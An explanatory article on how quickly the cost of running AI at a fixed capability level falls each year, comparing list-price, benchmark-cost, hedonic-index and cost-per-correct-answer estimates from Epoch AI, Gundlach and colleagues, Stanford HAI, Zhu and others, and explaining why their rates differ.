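# How fast the cost of running AI at a fixed capability falls

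## What is being measured, and how a yearly rate is calculated

The cost of running AI at a fixed capability is the money or computation needed to get work of a given standard from the cheapest AI system available at the time. When OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in 2023, it charged $30 per million units of text the model read and $60 per million it wrote, according to *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). By December 2024 a model that scored higher than GPT-4 on a test of advanced science cost about one three-hundredth as much per unit of text.

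There is much less agreement about the yearly rate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, put it at 13× in September 2026, meaning that the same thing costs a thirteenth as much a year later. One series in its earlier study of list prices fell at 900× a year, and some published figures are below 2×. Buyers need the rate to budget. Forecasters use it to estimate when AI systems will compete with human labor on cost, a use that Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) intend in *The Price of Progress*. People who propose legal limits on computation follow the rate because a fixed cap on the speed of an AI system's arithmetic permits more work each year if the same work takes less arithmetic.

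### Tokens, inference, benchmarks and FLOP

Language models handle text in pieces called tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that one token of English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Providers usually charge for inference by the token, with one price per million input tokens (the text the customer supplies) and a higher price per million output tokens (the text the model generates). Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI charges for those steps as output even though the customer may never see them.

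A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The most important one in this section is GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) uses GPQA as its leading example of a saturated benchmark, one on which the best models score so well that it no longer separates them. A saturated benchmark can still be used to track the price of reaching an older, lower score. The capability threshold is the score that a cheaper model has to match or exceed, often that of a well-known older model.

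A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. A job of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP therefore takes two seconds on hardware that sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Researchers commonly estimate the computation needed to run a language model as two FLOP per generated token for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning* (2026) uses this approximation. Many large models now use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) points out that the number of active parameters is a better guide to computation for these models. A model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, needs about 74 billion FLOP per token, rather than the 1.3 trillion that counting every parameter would give.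 The approximation leaves out the work of relating each new token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

### Price per token, cost per task and computation per task

Price per token is the provider's list price. Input and output tokens have different prices, so analysts combine them, though in different ways. Epoch AI's price study weights input to output at 3:1, which makes GPT-4's launch price (3 × $30 + $60) ÷ 4 = $37.50. Chen and colleagues add the two prices, which would make it $90. Either method can support a trend, but price levels are not comparable between studies that use different methods.

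Cost per task is what the customer actually pays to get something done:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Adding up this cost over every question in a test gives the benchmark cost. A stricter version divides the total by the number of correct answers, so that spending on wrong answers counts too. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) calculates this for the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 of them at about 2.5 cents per correct answer, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at about 21.6 cents each.

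Computation per task is roughly 2 × active parameters × tokens. This measure doesn't include prices, so profit margins, discounts and cheaper chips don't change it.

Price per token, cost per problem and computation per problem can move in different directions, as an invented example shows. Suppose an old model has 100 billion active parameters, costs $10 per million tokens and solves a certain kind of problem in 1,000 tokens. A new model has 10 billion active parameters and costs $2 per million tokens, but it reasons at length and uses 8,000 tokens to solve the same problem. The price per token has fallen by 80%, so the list price alone would suggest a fivefold improvement. But the cost of solving the problem has risen by 60%, from 1.0 cent to 1.6 cents. The computation needed has fallen by 20%, from 2 × 10¹⁴ to 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.

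Models with lower list prices quite often cost more to run. Chen and colleagues ran eight reasoning models on nine benchmarks and compared them in pairs. In 55 of 252 comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to run. Moon reports that in a later version of the study, this happened in roughly one in three of 336 comparisons. On one AIME problem, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both found the right answer, but GPT-5.2 used 1,023 output tokens and Gemini used 12,335. Gemini's answer cost about two and a half times as much, even though its price per output token was less than a quarter of GPT-5.2's. Hidden reasoning is the main cause. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning tokens account for a median of 94.7% of the cost of runs with reasoning switched on.

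Computation per token can also mislead, because a small model may generate many more tokens than a large one. *OckBench* (2025) compares two models from the Qwen3.5 family. The one with 9 billion parameters averaged 116,200 tokens per problem and got 21.5% of the answers right, while a much larger one with 17 billion active parameters averaged 26,200 tokens and got 67.5% right. By the two-FLOP rule, the small model used about 2.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per problem, more than twice the large model's 0.9 × 10¹⁵.

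Token counts can also fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* reports that a score of about 27% on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, took about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million in December 2025. A list-price series would have missed this more than eightfold reduction. Price per token can therefore overstate or understate what a fixed capability costs.

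### The standard method

Most estimates of the yearly rate follow a recipe close to the one in Epoch AI's study of list prices:

1. Choose a benchmark and a threshold score, such as GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond.
2. Go through all models in order of release date. Keep a model only if it scores at or above the threshold and is cheaper than every earlier model that does. A price cut on an existing model counts as a new entry.
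3. Take the logarithm of each price and fit a straight line to the logarithms against time.
4. Convert the slope of the line to an annual reduction factor, the number by which the cost is divided each year.

The logarithm is there because a price that halves every few months traces a curve on an ordinary scale and a straight line on a logarithmic one. Epoch AI also checked the alternative and found that a straight line through the raw prices fitted much worse. With base-ten logarithms the fitted line is log₁₀(price) = a − b × t, where t is time in years, and the annual reduction factor is R = 10ᵇ. The slope b is then the fall in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. Two other conversions are useful:

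- halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln R
- percentage fall per year = 100 × (1 − 1/R)

| Annual reduction factor | Halving time | Fall per year | Orders of magnitude per year | What $100 of work costs a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | 15.7 months | 41% | 0.23 | $58.82 |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 67% | 0.48 | $33.33 |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 90% | 1.00 | $10.00 |
| 40× | 2.3 months | 97.5% | 1.60 | $2.50 |
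| 900× | 1.2 months | 99.9% | 2.95 | $0.11 |

Percentages are a poor scale for fast declines because 97.5% and 99.9% look close, although the reduction factors they represent differ by a factor of more than 20. They are also ambiguous, because 30% a year can mean a fall in cost or a gain in performance per dollar. Gundlach and colleagues treat a hardware trend of 30% a year as a fall in cost, which is a reduction factor of 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43×. A 30% yearly gain in performance per dollar would be only 1.3×.

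The selection rule in step 2 makes every price on the list lower than the one before it, so the method cannot produce a rising trend. A long gap without a new cheapest model affects the rate only once such a model arrives. If the price stalls at the end of the period, the fitted line stops at the last cut and the rate does not include the stall.

Gundlach and colleagues regress the logarithm of benchmark cost on both the date and the score instead of fixing one threshold. They first drop any model that an earlier model beat on both score and cost. The coefficient on the date converts to an annual reduction factor as before. This method uses many more observations (53 on GPQA Diamond, where Epoch AI's GPT-4 series has six), but it assumes that cost falls at the same rate at every score. They therefore also fit separate trends within bands of similar scores.

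A yearly rate of price decline measures progress only if capability is held fixed. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, fits the same kind of exponential curve but groups models by price, with an economy tier below $0.50 per million input tokens, a middle tier up to $5 and a flagship tier above that. Prices halve every 1.10 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, or about 1.9× and 1.6× a year. The flagship tier shows hardly any trend. These rates are slow largely because a model that becomes cheap enough drops out of its tier, and a better model takes its place at the old price. Du's figures therefore describe what providers charge within each segment of the market, and are not low estimates of how fast a fixed capability gets cheaper.

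### A worked case: GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond

GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond. Six entries in Epoch AI's table pass the selection rule for that threshold, with prices in dollars per million tokens at the 3:1 blend:

| Date | Model | Score | Actual price | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 14, 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| November 6, 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
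| February 26, 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| March 4, 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| May 10, 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| December 13, 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

The simplest calculation uses only the first and last actual prices. The price fell by a factor of 37.50 ÷ 0.12 = 312.5 over 640 days, or 1.752 years. The yearly factor is 312.5 raised to the power 1/1.752, or about 26.5.

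The fitted line starts at $53.03 and ends at $0.08, a factor of about 663 over the same 640 days. That comes to about 41× a year, which Epoch AI reports as 40×. (The $0.08 is itself a rounded figure, and refitting the line to the six actual prices gives a rate nearer 42×.)

The two answers differ because the price did not fall steadily. It fell from $15.00 to $0.13 in the six months between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, including a twelvefold drop in one week when Claude 3 Haiku followed Mistral Large. It barely moved in the next seven months. A least-squares fit uses all six points, and the steep drop in the middle makes the fitted line steeper, with GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large well above it and Haiku and Gemini well below. The line therefore starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's, so it shows a larger drop than actually occurred. The endpoint method uses only the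 first and last prices, so its result depends on which two dates one picks. If the series had ended with Gemini 1.5 Flash in May 2024, the endpoint method would have given about 133× a year.

Neither figure is precise enough to report to two significant digits. The usual 90% confidence interval for a line through these six points is roughly 4× to 400× a year, and even that is only a rough guide, because the points were selected for being cheaper than their predecessors. The scores are uncertain as well. Epoch AI had no GPQA Diamond result for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so it assumed that version's score matched that of the June version, which had performed similarly on other tests. Haiku, the model behind the one-week drop, only matches the 33% threshold, and scores on this benchmark have a standard error of around three percentage points.

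## Evidence from list prices per token

Researchers have tracked the price of reaching many scores in this way, including GPT-4's science score. The best-known yearly rates of decline come from public price lists, which are easy to collect.

### The tenfold-a-year figure

The claim that AI gets ten times cheaper every year goes back to Appenzeller's *Welcome to LLMflation* (2024), a post on the website of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. For each month, Appenzeller looked for the cheapest model that scored at least 42% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The search covered models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Meta's Llama models, which are open-weight (anyone can download their parameters and run them). Appenzeller took old prices from the Internet Archive and used a simple average of input and output prices.

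In November 2021, GPT-3 was the only model that scored 42%, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, a small Llama model reached the same score at $0.06 per million tokens, a thousandfold fall, or 10× a year. For a score of 83%, which GPT-4 first reached in March 2023, the price fell by a factor of about 62 in 20 months, or roughly 12× a year.

Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies, and the post ends by telling readers that it is a great time to be an entrepreneur. The firm has an interest in the conclusion, but its figures are consistent with other data. In Epoch AI's table, the price of matching GPT-3 on MMLU falls from $60 in November 2021 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 10.5× a year. The generalization has weaker support because it rests on two scores on a single test, and Appenzeller concedes that developers can train their models on that test, deliberately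 or not. He also thought the decline might slow because some of its causes, such as the switch from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic, may not continue.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the same rate three months later in *Three Observations*, a February 2025 blog post, writing that the cost of a given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months". His only example is the price per token from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024, which he says dropped about 150×. But at Epoch AI's 3:1 blend of list prices, GPT-4 cost $37.50 and GPT-4o cost $7.50 at launch, a fall of 5×. The 150× figure fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released in July 2024 at a blended $0.26, about 144× less than GPT-4. GPT-4o mini scored below GPT-4 on MMLU, however, so it is not a cheaper equivalent on every test. The yearly rates are about 4× for GPT-4o and about 40× for GPT-4o mini, and neither is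 close to 10×.

### Epoch AI's price study

Epoch AI did the same analysis on a larger scale in 2025, with data up to February. It used six benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, MMLU, two sets of mathematics problems (MATH-500 and the hardest level of MATH), the programming test HumanEval, and Chatbot Arena, which rates chatbots by having people vote between two chatbots' answers. Whenever a new model beat all earlier ones on a benchmark, its score became a threshold. Epoch AI then calculated a rate for every threshold with at least four entries, in the same way as for GPT-4's science score. This produced 21 price series, with thresholds ranging from GPT-3's level to that of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

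Epoch AI used the developer's price where the developer sold access to the model, and otherwise the median price among the companies hosting it. It excluded reasoning models because their long outputs would make price per token a misleading comparison.

Prices fell by between 9× and 900× a year, with a median of 50×, and the rate depends heavily on the test, the score and the period. The price of reaching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU fell slowest, and the price of reaching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond fell fastest. Epoch AI's headline figure of 40× a year is the rate for only one series, the GPT-4 example above.

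The 21 series are not independent, because they draw on only 36 distinct observations, and three cheap models (Microsoft's Phi 4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash) are the last entries in 19 of the series. Phi 4 is the last entry in nine, including the 900× series. It qualified for the 900× series by scoring 53%, exactly the same as GPT-4o. If it had scored one point lower, the next models to qualify would have been DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the same method would have given about 150× a year.

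Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were also the most recent, so it was less clear they would persist. When it excluded prices from before January 2024, the median rate rose from 50× to 200× per year. The 900× series supports the warning. It covers seven months, during which the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens. A full year at that pace would have brought the price below one cent by May 2025, but the cheapest of the 318 models that Du looked up in March 2026, at any level of quality, still cost one cent.

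Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) gives a much lower figure, reporting that the price of equal performance fell by more than 10× between April 2023 and March 2025. A tenfold drop over those two years is only about 3× a year, and even the slowest series fell much faster than this minimum.

### The 280-fold fall at GPT-3.5's level

*The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025), an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), covers the price of matching GPT-3.5's score of 64.8% on MMLU. That price fell from $20.00 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, when Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B became the cheapest model at that level. The report calls this a more than 280-fold reduction in approximately 18 months, and HAI's shorter news summary, *AI Index 2025* (2025), repeats the claim. The threshold, both prices and the model all match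 entries in Epoch AI's table, so this widely quoted figure comes from the same data and is not an independent estimate.

The 280-fold price fall between the two dates took 22 months (673 days), not 18. Using 18 months gives a fall of about 43× a year, double the 21.5× a year that the correct interval gives. A line fitted through all seven prices in the series gives about 16× a year.

The fitted rate is the lower one because the largest cut came at the beginning. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023, three months into the series, at $2.00, a tenth of GPT-3.5's price. That one cut by one company accounts for about 40% of the whole decline on a logarithmic scale. The fitted line starts at about $10 rather than $20, so it shows a smaller total fall. From March 2023 to October 2024 the price fell from $2.00 to $0.07, or about 8× a year.

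The highlights of the research and development chapter in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) include no figure for inference prices, and the chapter's section on inference is about energy use. In the highlights of the economy chapter, Stanford HAI emphasizes record spending on computation and infrastructure. The 280-fold figure covers a period that ended in October 2024.

### Why price tiers and medians do not hold capability fixed

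The slow rates that Du found within price tiers rest on only 60 prices from 2020 to 2026. For the 12 flagship prices, the fitted price halves only every 3.6 years, and the date explains just 3% of the variation. New top models keep launching at high prices. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, its first full reasoning model, and $75 for GPT-4.5, roughly 30 times the price of GPT-4o. The date explains 19% of the variation in the economy tier and 31% in the middle tier, so those fits are loose too. Du also doesn't apply the tier boundaries strictly. Middle-tier models should cost at most $5, but the fitted line for that tier starts at about $61 in 2020.

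Using a composite quality score, Du separately estimates that the cost at equal quality fell 99.3% between early 2023 and late 2025. That is about 140-fold, or 6× a year, compared with less than 2× within any of the tiers.

A median price doesn't hold capability fixed either. Du puts the median at about $30 per million input tokens in early 2023 and under $0.50 in early 2026. Suppose a market has five models that cost $1, $2, $5, $10 and $20, and companies then add four tiny models at $0.10 that are worse than all of them. The median drops from $5 to $1, although nobody can buy any of the old capabilities for less. If instead a better model replaces each of the five at the same price, the median stays at $5, but buyers may be able to pay $10 for what used to cost $20.

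The real market since 2024 looks more like the case with the steady median. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) collected prices and usage from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access hundreds of models. The distribution of prices on offer has been fairly stable since early 2024, and the average price customers pay per token has stayed roughly constant. Meanwhile, the price of capability that was state of the art in 2023 fell by a factor of about 1,000. Customers probably moved to better models as the older capabilities became cheap.

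Comparisons between individual products can mislead in the same way. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-3's price of $60 in 2020 with the $1 that OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Luna, its low-cost model, in July 2026. This 60-fold fall works out to about 2× a year, but that rate greatly understates the fall at GPT-3's level because Luna is far more capable. The paper also compares Luna with GPT-5.5, a flagship model that OpenAI had released eleven weeks earlier at five times the price. Luna did better on 9 of the 23 benchmarks with results for both models, so on those 9, buyers could get GPT-5.5's performance for a fifth of the price within eleven weeks. Luna did worse on the other 14, so it isn't a cheaper substitute for GPT-5.5 on those.

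### Price indices that adjust for quality

Economists who measure inflation have methods to account for products that improve while their prices stay the same. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applies these methods to AI models, using 21,024 list prices and a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores.

The simplest method is a matched-model index, which follows each model's own price from month to month. It misses most of the change because sellers rarely change the price of an existing model. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a closed model, whose developer controls who may offer it, changed in only 1.8% of weekly observations. Capability per dollar improves because new models enter at about the same price as the ones they surpass.

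A hedonic index deals with this by estimating how price depends on capability:

log(price) = constant + b × capability + month effect

The coefficient b is the extra price that a more capable model commands. The change in the month effect from one month to the next is the change in price at constant capability. Zhu re-estimated the equation in overlapping 13-month windows, so that b could change over time, and compared the result with simpler measures for January 2025 to July 2026:

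| Measure | Yearly change in log price | Annual reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Average list price of the models on sale | +0.07 | 0.93× (a rise) |
| Matched-model index | −0.07 | 1.07× |
| Hedonic index | −0.51 | 1.7× |
| Cheapest model above the median capability of January 2025 | −0.46 | 1.6× |
| Cheapest model above the 75th percentile of January 2025 | −0.84 | 2.3× |

The 95% interval for the hedonic index runs from 1.1× to 2.4×. The central estimate varies between 1.4× and 2.4×, depending on how Zhu treats errors in the capability scale and whether the scale includes six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data.

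The two rows for the cheapest model measure nearly the same thing as Epoch AI's series, but both show rates far below Epoch AI's slowest, 9×. Averaging over expensive models therefore can't fully explain the difference, and Zhu cites the different periods and thresholds. The 2.3× figure is weakly supported because only seven models were above that threshold in January 2025. Uncertainty about their capability alone could put the rate anywhere from 1.2× to 4.3×, and even 4.3× is less than half of 9×.

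The period also explains only part of the difference between estimates. The OECD's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (2025) reports falling quality-adjusted prices, and according to Zhu, its index fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 2.4× a year, while Epoch AI's series were falling much faster. The OECD index averages over the market and includes models for media other than text. A buyer who always switched to the cheapest adequate text model saw a much larger fall.

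### What list prices leave out

A list price contains the provider's profit margin as well as its cost:

price = cost ÷ (1 − margin)

If a provider's margin, measured as a share of the price, shrinks from 80% to 20%, the price drops from 5 times cost to 1.25 times cost. Customers pay a quarter of what they did, though the provider's cost has not changed. A margin can't keep shrinking like this year after year, so the effect distorts short series more than long ones. With these hypothetical margins, Appenzeller's thousandfold fall in price over three years would reflect a 250-fold fall in cost, or 6.3× a year instead of 10×. If the margin shrank by the same amount within a single year in which prices fell tenfold, costs would have fallen by only 2.5×.

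How much margins shrank is unclear. Epoch AI considered shrinking margins as a partial explanation for falling prices but found no clear evidence for it. Appenzeller counts thinner margins among the causes, because many companies can host the same open-weight model and compete on price. Demirer and colleagues found more than 20 providers for some of these models, and open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same capability score. Part of that gap may come from higher margins on closed models. But open-weight models handle less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter, so many customers evidently get something from closed models that benchmark scores don't capture. A series of lowest prices therefore often tracks the prices of models that most customers don't use.

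Du draws a stronger conclusion from the arrival of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI's o1 cost $15, and Du infers that the high price of reasoning models came from market power rather than cost. The comparison shows that a company would sell reasoning for less than OpenAI charged, but not what either company spent. The two models may have needed different amounts of computation, and DeepSeek may have sold R1 at a loss. Zhu accepts the general point that list prices may be far from cost where providers subsidize or set prices strategically.

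Many customers pay less than the list price. Providers give discounts for reusing text they have already processed (caching), for jobs that can wait (batch processing), and for customers who commit to a volume or negotiate a contract. The terms of large contracts are mostly secret, and OpenRouter only recently began to report cache prices. If discounts have grown, the prices customers pay have fallen faster than list prices. Even the list price can be ambiguous. One model in Zhu's data had three prices at its release: the developer's discounted launch price, the regular price that a marketplace recorded for the developer, and resellers' prices.

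List prices per token also don't account for speed. Demirer and colleagues compared providers that host identical open-weight models and found that about 14% of the observations had more than five times the output speed of the slowest provider. If the cheapest offers have become slower over time, a series of lowest prices overstates how much prices have fallen for anyone who needs quick answers.

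List prices also leave out how many tokens an answer takes. Epoch AI could avoid this problem in early 2025 by excluding reasoning models, but those models now dominate the top of the capability rankings. Zhu included them and also multiplied each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. This calculation did not establish any decline in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task, but it is a weak test because Zhu measured each model's token use only once, in the summer of 2026, and had to apply that figure to every earlier month.

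## Evidence from the cost of completing a test

List prices per token were a fair guide to the cost of an answer until reasoning models began generating long chains of intermediate steps, which are also billed. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord describes a reasoning model that makes good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long as its base model's. At the same price per token, each answer costs roughly 30 times as much.

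Price per token can also make a reasoning model look like a worse deal than it is. If a cheap model gets a hard problem wrong nine times out of ten, a customer may spend less with a model that costs more per token and usually gets it right. Several researchers have therefore tracked the cost of completing a benchmark instead. Most of the rates of decline they found are lower than those based on list prices.

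### A regression on archived prices

Gundlach and colleagues built the largest set of benchmark costs they know of. They took prices from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, using copies of its website that the Internet Archive saved between April 2024 and November 2025. For each model they used the lowest input price and the lowest output price from any provider. They took the number of tokens each model used on a test from Epoch AI. Epoch AI often runs a test 8 to 16 times, so the researchers divided the totals by the number of runs to get the cost of one run.

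The data cover GPQA Diamond, a practice version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on software engineering tasks. If a model's price changed, the new price counted as a separate observation. GPQA Diamond has the most data, with 138 observations from 93 models, and SWE-bench Verified has the least, with 21 from 19 models.

For each test they then fitted this equation, where t is time in years:

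log(benchmark cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

The logit of a score Y is ln(Y ÷ (1 − Y)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where gains are harder. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the logit, while a rise from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. β₁ is the extra cost that goes with a higher score, and β₂ is the yearly change in log cost at a given score. On GPQA Diamond, β₂ is about −1.67, so the cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of about e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

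The main estimates use only the price-performance frontier, the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Gundlach and colleagues argue that a customer who watches costs would choose among these models. They also ran the regression on all models, and separately on open-weight models:

| Test | Models in the regression | Annual reduction factor | 90% interval | Observations |
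|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Frontier | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 53 |
| GPQA Diamond | All | 3.8× | 2.1× to 6.8× | 135 |
| GPQA Diamond | Frontier, open-weight | 4.6× | 2.2× to 9.6× | 35 |
| GPQA Diamond | All open-weight | 1.2× | 0.6× to 2.4× | 72 |
| AIME | Frontier | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 42 |
| AIME | All | 7.0× | 3.7× to 13.2× | 109 |
| AIME | Frontier, open-weight | 4.7× | 1.9× to 11.3× | 30 |
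| AIME | All open-weight | 2.7× | 1.4× to 5.2× | 55 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Frontier | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× | 13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | All | 1.6× | 0.4× to 6.9× | 21 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize the frontier results as a 5× to 10× fall in cost per year. At the central estimates, $10 of work at the standard of GPQA Diamond costs $1.88 a year later, halving about every 5.0 months, and $10 of AIME work costs $0.86, halving about every 3.4 months. The SWE-bench Verified estimate looks similar, but they acknowledge that its interval extends below 1×, so the data are compatible with no decline.

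These intervals probably understate the true uncertainty. The regression treats errors as independent across observations, but one model can supply several observations with the same score and token count. Gundlach and colleagues also left out price increases, most of which they attribute to cheap providers that stopped hosting old models. The omission is therefore defensible, but it can only make the estimated decline faster.

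The rates for all models are lower because, according to Gundlach and colleagues, developers also aim for speed and for abilities that these tests don't measure. Restricting the sample to frontier models also steepens the trend by itself. Early in the data a model has few predecessors, so an overpriced one can stay in the sample. By late 2025 a new model stays in only if none of dozens of predecessors scored higher for less money. The frontier rate is right for a customer who can switch freely and so benefits from each new low, but it is too high for the typical model.

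The frontier rates for open-weight models are 4.6× and 4.7×. On AIME this is well below the 11.7× for the whole frontier, though the two intervals overlap a good deal. Part of the whole frontier's faster decline may come from shrinking margins on closed models, which face less competition. Gundlach and colleagues use the open-weight rates to estimate technical progress at about 3× a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

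They give three reasons why their rates are so far below Epoch AI's, whose median was 50× a year. One is that the cost of running a benchmark depends on how many tokens a model uses, and recent models, especially reasoning models, use more. But Epoch AI had excluded reasoning models, so their long outputs can't have inflated its rates. Token counts can explain the gap only if the cheaper non-reasoning models in Epoch AI's series also wrote longer answers than the models they undercut.

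The two studies' results may also differ because they cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues have no data from before April 2024, so they may have missed unusually fast declines when the technology was new. Epoch AI's results make this doubtful, because its median rate rose to 200× when it excluded prices from before January 2024. A slowdown after February 2025, when Epoch AI's data end, would fit both studies better.

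The remaining reason, sample size, is the most convincing. With almost ten times as many models per test, a single cheap release such as Phi 4 affects the result much less. The main regression also pools all score levels, which hides large differences. Within bands of similar GPQA Diamond scores, the rates range from 1.7× to 31×.

### Cost per correct answer

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, measure what a customer should expect to spend to get one correct answer to a given problem:

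cost-of-pass = expected cost of one attempt ÷ probability that the attempt is correct

The division works because a model that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average. Suppose one model costs 2 cents per attempt and is right 10% of the time, while another costs 6 cents and is right 60% of the time. The cost-of-pass is 20 cents for the first model and 10 cents for the second. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and it leaves out the cost of checking which answer is correct. Checking a sum is easy, but checking can be the most expensive part of answering a legal or medical question.

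If no model can solve a problem, its cost-of-pass is infinite. Erol and colleagues avoid this by adding a human expert who almost always succeeds, at a cost estimated from typical pay and working time. For each problem they take the cost of the cheapest option, human or AI, and average these costs over all the problems in a test. They call the result the frontier cost-of-pass.

The frontier cost-of-pass can fall even when no existing capability gets cheaper. Suppose a test has two problems and an expert charges $20 to solve each. A model can solve one for 10 cents, but only the expert can solve the other, so the average cost is $10.05 per problem. If a new model then solves the second problem for $1, the average drops to 55 cents, although nobody has lowered a price. The measure tracks the cost of a fixed set of work as AI takes over more of it from people, which is useful for forecasting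 competition with human labor but isn't the same as the cost of a fixed AI capability.

Erol and colleagues applied the measure to ten models released between May 2024 and February 2025. They report that the frontier cost-of-pass halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on the 2024 AIME. Gundlach and colleagues convert these halving times to cost declines of 24.5× and 3.2× a year, which they cite as broadly similar to their own results.

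The conversion is risky because of the curve behind the halving times:

frontier cost-of-pass = a × e^(−b × t) + c

The halving time, ln 2 ÷ b, describes only the part of the cost above or below the constant c. The total can fall much faster or slower. Erol and colleagues' dollar figures for individual models allow a rough check. The average AIME problem cost $14.01 with GPT-4o, the earliest of the ten models, and a human expert available, and $2.03 with o3-mini and an expert. The frontier cost therefore fell at least 6.9-fold in about nine months, or 13× a year, four times the rate the halving time implies. On MATH-500 the cost fell from $0.96 with GPT-4o to $0.21 with DeepSeek's R1, at least 7.6× a year.

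These rates are closer than the converted halving times to those of Gundlach and colleagues, but they measure something different. Most of the $14.01 was the price of human experts for problems that GPT-4o couldn't solve, so the cost on AIME fell mainly because later models could solve them.

Costs on other tests in the study had no steady trend. On grade-school mathematics, two-digit addition and tests of knowledge, the cost typically dropped sharply with the first few models and then leveled off. Reasoning models lowered the final cost on hard mathematics, despite their higher prices per token. Without them, it would have been about 5.3 times as high on AIME and 3.9 times as high on MATH-500. Erol and colleagues tried asking the non-reasoning models the same question three or four times and taking the most common answer. This did not reduce the cost of a correct answer on any of the six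 tests.

### Coding tests and FrontierMath

Costs fall faster on coding tests. WeirdML is a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks for which a model writes code and improves it over five rounds of feedback. Between July 2023 and August 2025, the cost of reaching a given score on WeirdML halved about every two months, a 64-fold fall per year. GPT-4 cost about 60 cents per task in June 2023. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, later matched its score for about 0.14 cents per task, a 430-fold fall.

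The two-month figure is less reliable than the 430-fold fall. If costs had halved every two months for two years, they would have fallen by a factor of 4,096. Part of the difference arises because the calculation assigns the Llama model's mid-2025 price to the model's release date in December 2024. The fall at GPT-4's level is about 57× a year if counted up to the release date, but about 21× a year if counted up to June 2025.

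The estimate also depends on how the line is fitted. Ordinary least squares, which assumes all the error is in the costs, gives a halving time of 2.4 months on WeirdML, or a 33× fall per year. Assuming all the error is in the dates gives 1.7 months, or about 150× per year, and the two-month figure is a compromise between the two. Aider Polyglot, a test of 225 programming exercises in six languages, has only about a year of usable data, and the same choices give estimates from 31× to 3,200× per year. Other studies mostly use ordinary least squares, so their results should be compared with 33× for WeirdML and 31× for Aider Polyglot.

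Both are still well above the 5× to 12× that Gundlach and colleagues found. One likely cause is that each series begins when a model first reaches a given score. That model is often the most advanced on the market and sold at a premium, so the first cheaper rival produces a steep drop. A regression that pools all models gives less weight to these early drops. The series for different scores also share many of the same models, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

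Reasoning models can get cheaper to use even as their tokens get more expensive. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, o4-mini at high reasoning effort and GPT-5.2 at low effort. To score about 27%, o4-mini used 43 million tokens and GPT-5.2 used 5 million. GPT-5.2's output tokens were roughly three times as expensive, so the cost of the test fell by a factor of about 3 in eight months, or 5.2× a year.

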